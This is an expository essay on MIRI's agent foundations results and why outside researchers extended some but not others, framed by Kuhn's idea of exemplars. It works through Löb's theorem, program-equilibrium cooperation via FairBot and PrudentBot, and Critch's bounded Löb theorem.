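# Why some agent foundations results were extended by outside researchers and others were not

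## What are the five results, and what do they have in common?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how idealized agents reason, decide and trust their successors. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an idealized agent has far more computing time and memory than any real machine. Researchers can then ask what good reasoning is before asking how a machine with limited time and memory could do it. The field began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated mission is to ensure that machines smarter than people benefit the world.

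Between 2013 and 2016, eleven researchers at and around MIRI published five formal results: tiling agents, Löbian cooperation, reflective oracles, logical induction and quantilization. Researchers elsewhere later proved new theorems using some of these results and mostly only cited the others.

### MIRI's research programme

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme behind most of this work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They worried that a system smarter than its designers would find ways of pursuing its goal that no test had revealed. They therefore wanted a formal account of the problem such a system is supposed to solve, and they took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal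 solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but practical chess programs use the same concept. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to provide similar concepts for intelligence in general.

Logical uncertainty, one of the three topics that matter most here, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a known program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. One can learn the output by thinking longer, without observing anything. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure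 of the digit as of the sum.

Decision theory, in MIRI's sense, is the study of what would happen if a deterministic program chose an action that it will not choose. The remaining topic is trust in one's successors. A program that designs a more intelligent program cannot work out in advance everything the new one will do, since it would then be just as intelligent itself. It has to approve the successor on general grounds. The agenda also covered models of the world, the learning of human values, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

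*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from MIRI, later organized these problems around a contrast between two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, can alter herself, and may meet copies of herself. Standard theories of rational action describe Alexei. For example, the hypotheses of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's best-known mathematical model of a general agent, cover every environment that a program could simulate, but no program can run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the theory still missing for Emmy into four areas: decision theory, models of the world that fit inside the agent, delegation to a successor,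 and keeping the agent's own parts from working against it.

Soares and Fallenstein's criteria for choosing problems bear on what outsiders later did with the results. They wanted problems that allowed immediate progress, were specific to alignment, and could not be safely left to AI systems. They also wanted "uncrowded" problems, and left out program verification because an active community already studied it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to reviews that a grant-maker had commissioned, wrote that MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and that such problems often fit awkwardly into academia. MIRI did want others to join the work, and on its page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* it offered the open problems as a guide for researchers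 eager to begin. But a group that looks for uncrowded problems should expect few researchers to be working on related ones, and anyone who took up its results would usually have to come from another field.

Experiments play almost no part in this work. In the essay *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works in the field, defends this by comparing it to the theory of computation, which in his view Alan Turing founded in 1936 without experiments. A commenter replied that computation may have been unusually lucky, since many intuitive notions have never yielded a clean formal theory, and that a theory of agents should apply to humans and current AI models, which anyone can test. Either way, a newcomer to agent foundations starts from definitions and theorems, without experimental data.

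### Utility, games and equilibrium

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss for a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it is better than a certain utility of 4. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea from Daniel Bernoulli, who shifted attention from money to utility in 1738, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built an axiomatic theory on it in 1944.

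Game theory deals with cases where the outcome also depends on other agents' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes at length an older argument in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. When their choices differ, a customary choice of payoffs is 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Row gains by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

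A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomize. In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the picks match, and the second wins it if they differ. Whatever the picks are, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick heads with probability one half.

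When a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the two are certain to make the same choice, so they get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. But neither copy can influence the other, and a player that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect. Soares and Fallenstein think the usual conclusion that the program should defect is wrong. They ask how a better theory would treat an opponent that runs the same method in another programming language, or one that matches the player 98% of the time. Many philosophers would not accept that defection is a mistake here. Barasz and colleagues themselves call it controversial, to say the least, that similarity between two players is enough to justify cooperation.

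### Programs, proofs and Löb's theorem

A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops with the correct output. Many functions are not computable. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The usual way to prove this is to imagine a program that predicts its own behavior and then does the opposite. The same argument can cause problems for any agent that has to predict agents like itself.

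A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference so explicit that a program can check every proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a system of axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ, "box phi", for the arithmetical sentence expressing that φ has a proof. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ expresses that the system is consistent, meaning that it has no proof of a contradiction.

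Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal system can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further. A mathematician will happily grant, of any sentence φ, that if she can prove φ then φ is true. One might expect a formal system to prove as much about itself. Löb showed that it does so only for sentences that it proves anyway. In symbols:

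□(□φ → φ) → □φ

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that a system S proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and let T be S with the added assumption that φ is false. T then proves that S does not prove φ. But S fails to prove φ exactly when "not φ" can be added to S without contradiction, that is, when T is consistent. So T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem T must be inconsistent. This means that S contradicts "not φ", so S proves φ.

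Demski and Garrabrant give an example of how this piece of logic can lead to a bad decision. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It first searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. This looks safe, since the ten is worth more.

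Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P is provable, then given enough time the program finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. More time would not help, because the extra time is what lets it find the proof.

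### The five results

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an agent could approve a successor that reasons by the same principles, which could then approve its own successor, and so on without end, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest design fails because a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle. MIRI released the work in its own series on open problems, as an early draft of about 20,000 words for readers comfortable with mathematics.

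Barasz and colleagues released their paper on Löbian cooperation as a preprint in January 2014. They used Löb's theorem to show that two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, even if they aren't identical, and without ever cooperating with a program that defects against them.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, asked whether game theory could work without treating players as special. Ordinary programs that try to predict one another run into endless loops or contradictions, so the paper introduced an imaginary device the programs can consult, the reflective oracle, and proved that rational agents with access to one play a Nash equilibrium. A shorter version appeared at LORI-V, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction held in Taipei that October.

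*Logical Induction* came out in September 2016 as a preprint with more than a hundred pages of theorems and proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that it has not yet proved or refuted. They proposed a single criterion, which treats probabilities as prices on a market that no efficient trader can exploit. They also gave an algorithm that meets this criterion. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, followed in 2017.

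Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI, a large general AI conference. She asked how an agent could use an imperfectly stated objective without pushing it to harmful extremes. A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions rather than taking the single highest-scoring action.

### Four results about self-reference, and one about caution

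In every result except quantilization, an agent must reason about something that contains the agent's own reasoning. A tiling agent judges a successor that uses the agent's own proof methods. A program in Löbian cooperation looks for proofs about an opponent that is looking for proofs about it. With reflective oracles, each player predicts players who are predicting it, and a logical inductor assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. These agents are all in Emmy's position, and the obvious approach leads to a regress or a paradox.

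The ways out use two kinds of mathematics. Tiling agents and Löbian cooperation both rely on provability and Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle for tiling agents but makes Löbian cooperation possible. Reflective oracles and logical induction rely on fixed points, which are values that an operation leaves unchanged. For example, if an agent must answer yes or no and will then do the opposite of its answer, no answer is right. If it can instead answer with a probability p, and the operation turns p into 1 − p, then one half is a fixed point and resolves the paradox. Fallenstein and colleagues use a far more general fixed-point theorem to the same effect, and Garrabrant and colleagues use one to find prices for their market.

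All four are also a long way from any usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares said the work relies on logic for convenience, since logic is the main mathematical tool for stating claims about what programs do. One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that real AI systems would face the same difficulties, because such systems would weigh evidence about their own reliability much as people do. Soares agreed with most of that, but held that a practical method that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. His argument supports studying the ideal case first, but it gives researchers with other interests little reason to join in.

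Quantilization has none of these features. The agent need not model itself or meet similar agents, and the argument uses only probabilities and expected values, not provability or fixed points. Its subject also belongs less to the 2014 agenda than to a parallel one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed problems with learning systems, including how to avoid undesirable behaviour when the objective does not quite match what the designers intended. MIRI gave the older agenda the title "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016, to distinguish it from the newer one, as it explained in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

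One small group produced all five results within about three years. Taylor was an author of three, and Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky each contributed to two. Later work by others has been spread unevenly across the five. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on reflective oracles to meet requirements that game theorists set out in 1993, and lists further questions about the oracles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to tiling in *Understanding Trust* (2025), using agents that maximize expected utility. Twelve years after the first draft on tiling, they described their work as a sketch of basic results. MIRI changed course in the meantime, which may explain part of the contrast. The results themselves may explain another part, if only some of them could serve as what Thomas Kuhn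 called exemplars, solved problems on which newcomers model their own work.

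## What is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, and how would one recognize one here?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" to mean research building on past achievements that a community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its work. Scientists doing normal science rarely argue about fundamentals. They solve puzzles, and they take both the puzzles and the ways of solving them from those shared achievements. Kuhn called these achievements paradigms.

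### Two meanings of "paradigm"

The word "paradigm" soon caused trouble, partly because Kuhn used it loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, found at least twenty-two different uses of it in the book, according to Kuhn. With that many meanings, almost anything can qualify as a paradigm, so calling a result one tells us very little.

Kuhn replied in a postscript he wrote in 1969 for a new edition. He attributed most of the variety to careless style, since he had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm and sometimes part of one. That left two uses that he thought really differed. The broad one covers everything the members of a scientific community share, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix". It includes formulas nobody in the group disputes, such as f = ma, analogies such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as a preference for accurate predictions.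 The narrow use refers to one component of that matrix, the exemplar. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that shows students or researchers how to do their job. Students meet exemplars in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and researchers meet them later in journals.

The narrow use is close to what Masterman herself valued in the book. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), Masterman argued that a paradigm is an artefact for solving puzzles, not a metaphysical world-view, and that it can work before any theory exists. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, also thinks that the many senses of "paradigm" do less harm than critics suppose. Only the exemplar matters for the five results, so Masterman's complaint about those many senses has little force here.

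The distinction also helps with the term "pre-paradigmatic", which researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) often apply to their field. In 1962 Kuhn wrote as if young sciences had no paradigms, but he withdrew this in the postscript. He then thought that even the competing schools of an immature science have shared examples, and that maturity brings a kind of example that can support steady puzzle-solving. So a field can be in disarray as a whole while a few people in one part of it work productively from a single solved problem.

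### From Galileo's ramp to Bernoulli's tank

Kuhn thought exemplars mattered because physics students often report that they read a chapter, understand it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. They know that f = ma, but the formula looks different in every application. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and for a simple pendulum mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students get unstuck by seeing the new problem as like one they have already solved. A historian of optics who studied under Kuhn wrote in an essay called *Thomas Kuhn* that perhaps the most important lesson he taught was that a field's deepest elements are the least obvious ones, and that people learn them by comparing examples.

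Kuhn illustrates exemplars with three problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope to its starting height, however steep either slope is. He came to see this as the same situation as a pendulum with all its weight at a single point, which also swings back up to its starting height.

Christiaan Huygens wanted to find the center of oscillation of a real pendulum, such as a heavy rod, whose weight is spread along its length. This is the point at which one could concentrate all the weight without changing the time of the swing. Huygens imagined the rod as a row of Galileo's point pendulums tied together, then imagined cutting the ties mid-swing. Each point would rise freely to its own highest position, but their common center of gravity could rise only to the height from which the rod's center of gravity had fallen.

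Daniel Bernoulli then did the same for water flowing out of a hole in a tank. In a short interval, a small mass m of water leaves through the hole and the surface sinks a little. This is as if a mass m had descended from the surface to the hole, a distance h. Bernoulli imagined that each particle then moved upward on its own, like one of Huygens's released points. A particle with speed v can rise to a height of v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the tank is wide, the water still inside moves so little that its motion can be ignored. Ascent must equal descent, so v²/2g = h, and the water leaves at a speed of √(2gh).

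All three problems use one law, which physicists of the time put as "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn pointed out that these words are nearly useless to anyone who has not seen the problems. Bernoulli had to learn from Huygens's pendulum how a tank of water could be a case of descent and ascent. Kuhn compared this kind of imitation to the way judges work out an earlier common-law ruling further under new conditions. It differs from the imitation in a grammar book, where a student learns *amo, amas, amat* and conjugates other verbs in exactly the same way.

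### What an exemplar leaves for others to do

Kuhn said that the achievements that start a research tradition share two features. They are new enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave that group with all sorts of problems to solve. One of his examples is Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. After Franklin, researchers could take the foundations for granted and work on finer questions, and they increasingly reported their results in articles for one another rather than in books for the educated public.

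A puzzle of the kind that keeps such a tradition going has a solution that a skilled person can expect to find, and rules about what counts as one. Kuhn says that a cure for cancer and a lasting peace may not be puzzles, since they may have no solution. Under such rules, a child who scatters jigsaw pieces into a pretty picture has not solved the jigsaw. In the eighteenth century, astronomers repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravitation at small distances. In Kuhn's view, that would have replaced the puzzle with another one. In 1750, one of them found out how to solve the original puzzle without changing the law.

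Four tests follow from this account. A result is an exemplar to the extent that:

1. teachers present it to newcomers as a worked model;
2. researchers solve new problems by imitating its solution;
3. some of these researchers have no connection with its authors;
4. they agree on what counts as a solution.

An exemplar is above all a piece of work that others imitate. In mathematics, imitating a paper usually means adopting its definitions, changing an assumption, following the old proof until it fails, and repairing it there. Teaching a result is weaker evidence that it is an exemplar, because a lecturer may present a theorem as a curiosity that nobody intends to build on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of an exemplar: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of approaching them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. The tests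 of imitation and agreement cover all three.

The requirement of independence comes from Kuhn's remark about adherents. A research group will usually keep working on its own ideas for a while, since its members know them well and their jobs may depend on them. Outside researchers who take up the same ideas have chosen them over other work they could have done.

There don't need to be many outside researchers. Kuhn estimated that the communities that matter typically have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, and he thought that even a scientific revolution could happen in a group of under twenty-five. The outside researchers also don't have to share the original authors' purposes. In the early nineteenth century, chemists used the laws of combining weights that came out of John Dalton's atomic theory while disagreeing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed. Similarly, a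 game theorist could use a result from MIRI without any interest in superintelligent machines.

### Does Kuhn's account fit alignment research?

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues rely on Kuhn too much. One objection is that his theory has little support beyond the case studies in his book, because nobody has defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure them and then checked his claims against data from the decades since. This is a fair criticism of Kuhn's general account of how sciences develop through a cycle of normal science, crisis and revolution, but the four tests assume much less. One can find out whether Bernoulli modelled his solution on Huygens's by reading the two works, and the same is true of a theorem from 2016 and a later paper that cites it. The tests cannot explain why a result passed or failed, which takes separate evidence about the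 result and the people around it.

Another objection is that Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, whereas alignment researchers want to build an AI system that is good for humanity. They mostly agree about the goal but are unsure how to reach it. Kuhn would probably have accepted the contrast. He wrote that scientists can pick problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers and many doctors have to take on urgent problems whether or not the tools exist. Soares and Fallenstein wanted their problems to be both tractable and urgent.

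I think this objection shows that Kuhn is a poor guide to whether alignment research is succeeding, which is a separate question from whether anyone imitated a particular theorem. A result could become an exemplar in game theory without making any AI system safer. It could also inspire no further work but help its authors think more clearly, which may have been all MIRI wanted from it.

### Does mathematics have paradigms?

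All five results are mathematics, where it is less obvious that Kuhn's ideas apply. Altair and a collaborator discussed this in an online dialogue between Alex and Elizabeth about chaos theory and agent foundations. They noted that the sciences have an outside check on whether someone has solved a problem, because a good theory predicts what happens. Mathematicians do not exactly try to predict anything, so whether they have solved a problem can seem more subjective. They suggested that if agent foundations ever acquires a paradigm, it will be because someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it agrees that it is right.

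This has precedents. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians had a shared but vague idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out. Several proposed formal definitions. Turing's description of a simple machine convinced the others, and within a few years they had proved that the rival definitions were equivalent to his or narrower. Shannon's definition of information won acceptance in a similar way. He derived it from intuitive axioms, then proved theorems that would clearly be useful for building communication systems.

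Kuhn named mathematics, with astronomy, as a field whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, though he did not argue the point. His account of exemplars does not depend on prediction, since a student can learn to see one proof as similar to another just as a physicist sees flowing water as similar to a pendulum. He suggested that painters, too, model their pictures on earlier ones.

The main difficulty is agreement. Mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is valid, so nearly any theorem would pass if that were the test. But they can disagree for decades about whether a definition captures the intended idea. A theorem about "trust" between programs may be flawless and still leave readers unconvinced that it is about trust. A feeling of clarity doesn't settle this, since the dialogue concedes that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense.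 In the comments on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short post on alignment research, one commenter argued that groups agree far more easily on whether something works than on what it really is. The commenter allowed that a new idea can occasionally clear up everyone's confusion at once, as Turing's definition did, but thought this rare because people start from such different concepts.

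Later work offers a better check than readers' impressions. By proving other definitions equivalent to Turing's, mathematicians showed that they accepted his as a standard. The comparable sign in agent foundations would be researchers keeping a result's definitions fixed and competing to prove more with them. If each new paper instead proposes different definitions, researchers have not yet agreed on what would count as a solution, even if every proof is correct.

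### Mentions, uses and outside extensions

Applying the tests requires checking whether later papers mention a result or use it. A paper mentions a result if it cites it as background and relies on none of its definitions or proofs. For example, a survey of AI risk might cite logical induction as an example of research on reasoning with limited computing time, but the rest of its argument would still hold without that sentence. A paper uses a result if its own argument depends on the result's definitions or proofs. Lecture notes that work through the proof of Löbian cooperation use it in this sense, and they are evidence that the result is taught, although they add nothing new.

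An outside extension is a new theorem, algorithm or experiment that uses a result's definitions or proofs and comes from people who neither wrote the original nor worked at MIRI. A proof that a definition leads to an unwanted consequence counts as much as a generalization.

Some papers are written by a mix of outsiders and people who wrote the original paper or worked at MIRI. Such a paper is good evidence that people still solve problems with the result. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can do so independently, at least until they publish further work of their own. The outsiders may have mastered the technique, or the insider may have supplied the hard part, and readers can't tell which from the names on the paper.

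Citation counts are not enough to identify an exemplar. A paper can be cited hundreds of times because it is the standard reference on its topic and authors feel obliged to mention it in their introductions. If none of those authors uses its definitions, it has not served as an exemplar for them.

An exemplar can also be rarely cited. Kuhn observed that science students learn mainly from textbooks and hardly ever read the works that made the textbooks possible, so a physics student has no need to read Newton. The Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring electrical resistance, is one of Kuhn's exemplars, and people who use it seldom cite anyone for it. A community of twenty people will also produce few citations, however closely its members follow a shared model.

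This second possibility does not account for every neglected paper. Results take time to reach textbooks, and these five are only about ten years old. If researchers were solving new problems by imitating one of them, most would still cite the original, and their papers would use its definitions and proof steps. A result with few citations can therefore be an exemplar only if some of the papers citing it imitate it in this way.

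## How do programs cooperate by proof, and who took the result further?

Game theorists had been studying programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. In 1987 Ken Binmore suggested that players could be programs that exchange their Gödel numbers, whole numbers that represent their code, before the game starts. He thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in that game, but never with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004.

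### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. It needs access to its own code, which programmers can arrange with a trick called quining. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

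Neither player gains by switching to another program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which players choose programs instead of moves. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Economists and computer scientists later proved "folk theorems" about which outcomes these equilibria can sustain. The study of these games is now called open-source game theory. So Löbian cooperation, unlike most of MIRI's work, fit into an existing literature.

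CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it by even one character, even if the two would always behave the same way. Two people who wrote it in different languages would get 1 each. One could add a list of approved programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and the program would still work out nothing about its opponent. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

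### FairBot

FairBot instead looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If everything Peano Arithmetic proves about these programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

It is much less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues included his proof with his permission. They also gave a version for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

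1. □A → B, and □B → A. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, which makes B true. The same holds with the programs exchanged.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the theorem gives its conclusion.

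Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

The same argument does not prove mutual defection, because it fails at line 1. FairBot defects when there is no proof that the opponent cooperates. To get from "there is a proof that the opponent defects" to "there is no proof that it cooperates", Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that it never proves both. That would mean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

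The proof doesn't depend on how the two programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate. They cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. For example, one FairBot might use Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and another might add the axiom that it is inconsistent. These axioms contradict each other, but the argument above works in both systems.

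### Calculating the result of a match

Finding a new proof for every pair of programs would be slow. Barasz and colleagues instead used provability logic, which treats provability as an operator, □, and keeps only the general rules it obeys. They defined a modal agent as a program whose move depends only on whether certain claims are provable. These claims may concern what the opponent does against the agent itself and against some simpler agents. FairBot is a modal agent because it cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot). CliqueBot is not, because it reacts to how the opponent's code is written.

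A match between two modal agents then becomes a calculation over a row of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The claim □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at all lower-numbered worlds. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every claim of the form □φ is true there, including the claim that the system has proved a contradiction. A program's move at a world depends only on the moves at lower-numbered worlds, so one can calculate the moves in order, starting from world 0.

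| FairBot's move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

DefectBot is the program that always defects. At world 0, everything counts as provable, including "DefectBot cooperates", so FairBot cooperates. At world 1, that claim is provable only if it is true at world 0. It is false there, so FairBot defects at world 1 and at every later world. When FairBot meets FairBot, both cooperate at world 0 because everything is provable there. At world 1, each program's cooperation is provable because it was true at world 0, so both cooperate again, and the same reasoning applies at every later world.

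A program's actual move is the one its row settles on. Peano Arithmetic can prove that a program makes a move only if the program makes it at every world. It proves that two FairBots cooperate, but it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot cooperates at world 0.

The calculation always ends. As the world number rises, a claim of the form □φ can change from true to false but never back. Two modal agents involve only finitely many such claims, and once a step to the next world changes none of them, no later step will. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that did these calculations and checked the results.

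### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that decency doesn't require this. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something that would put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

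PrudentBot corrects the mistake by adding a second test. It cooperates with X if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that X defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

The table shows why the second test needs the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world except 0, where Peano Arithmetic counts as inconsistent. The extra axiom rules out world 0, so PA+1 can prove what Peano Arithmetic can't. The same calculation for PrudentBot gives:

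| PrudentBot's move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would defect against its own copy from world 1 onwards.

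Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent must consult an outside program, such as DefectBot, to cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. An agent that checks only how the opponent treats the agent itself can't do both. If it cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does, and it has no other information to tell the two apart.

No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. The modal agent TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

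The paper ended with five open problems. Two were whether there is a sensible definition of the best modal agent and whether one can analyze programs that reason about all possible opponents at once. The other three were what happens in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, with probabilities in place of proofs, and with more than two players.

### Programs with limited time

The programs described so far can search for proofs forever. Barasz and colleagues did not list this as a problem. They wrote that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known to logicians, and that all their theorems would carry over "with the right parameters". Much of the later work came from people trying to check this claim.

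Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his website, that several people had told him they expected programs with limited search to cooperate too. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, since some claims are hard to write up because they are false. He gave a proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and a version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

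Let FairBot-k be a FairBot that looks only at proofs of length k or less. It always finishes, since there are finitely many such proofs. Two copies might seem bound to defect, because each would need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no proof of length k could contain an endless regress.

Critch's theorem avoids the regress. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the formal system proves, for all large k at once, that if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. By the theorem, every φ(k) beyond some threshold then has a proof of length at most k. Let φ(k) be "FairBot-k cooperates with its copy". If this has a proof within the limit, FairBot-k finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds and the two programs cooperate for every k above the threshold.

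The proof fits within the limit because a single general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k mostly means writing that number down, and one million, for example, has only seven digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit.

A few months after the preprint, Stevens (2016) wrote a short note, *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, which accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it was useful. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also describe "non-standard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. If the threshold were one of these, two FairBots would cooperate only with an effectively infinite search limit. This would be a serious problem if the threshold existed only according to the formal system, but one can prove that it exists by ordinary mathematics outside the system, so it is an ordinary whole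 number.

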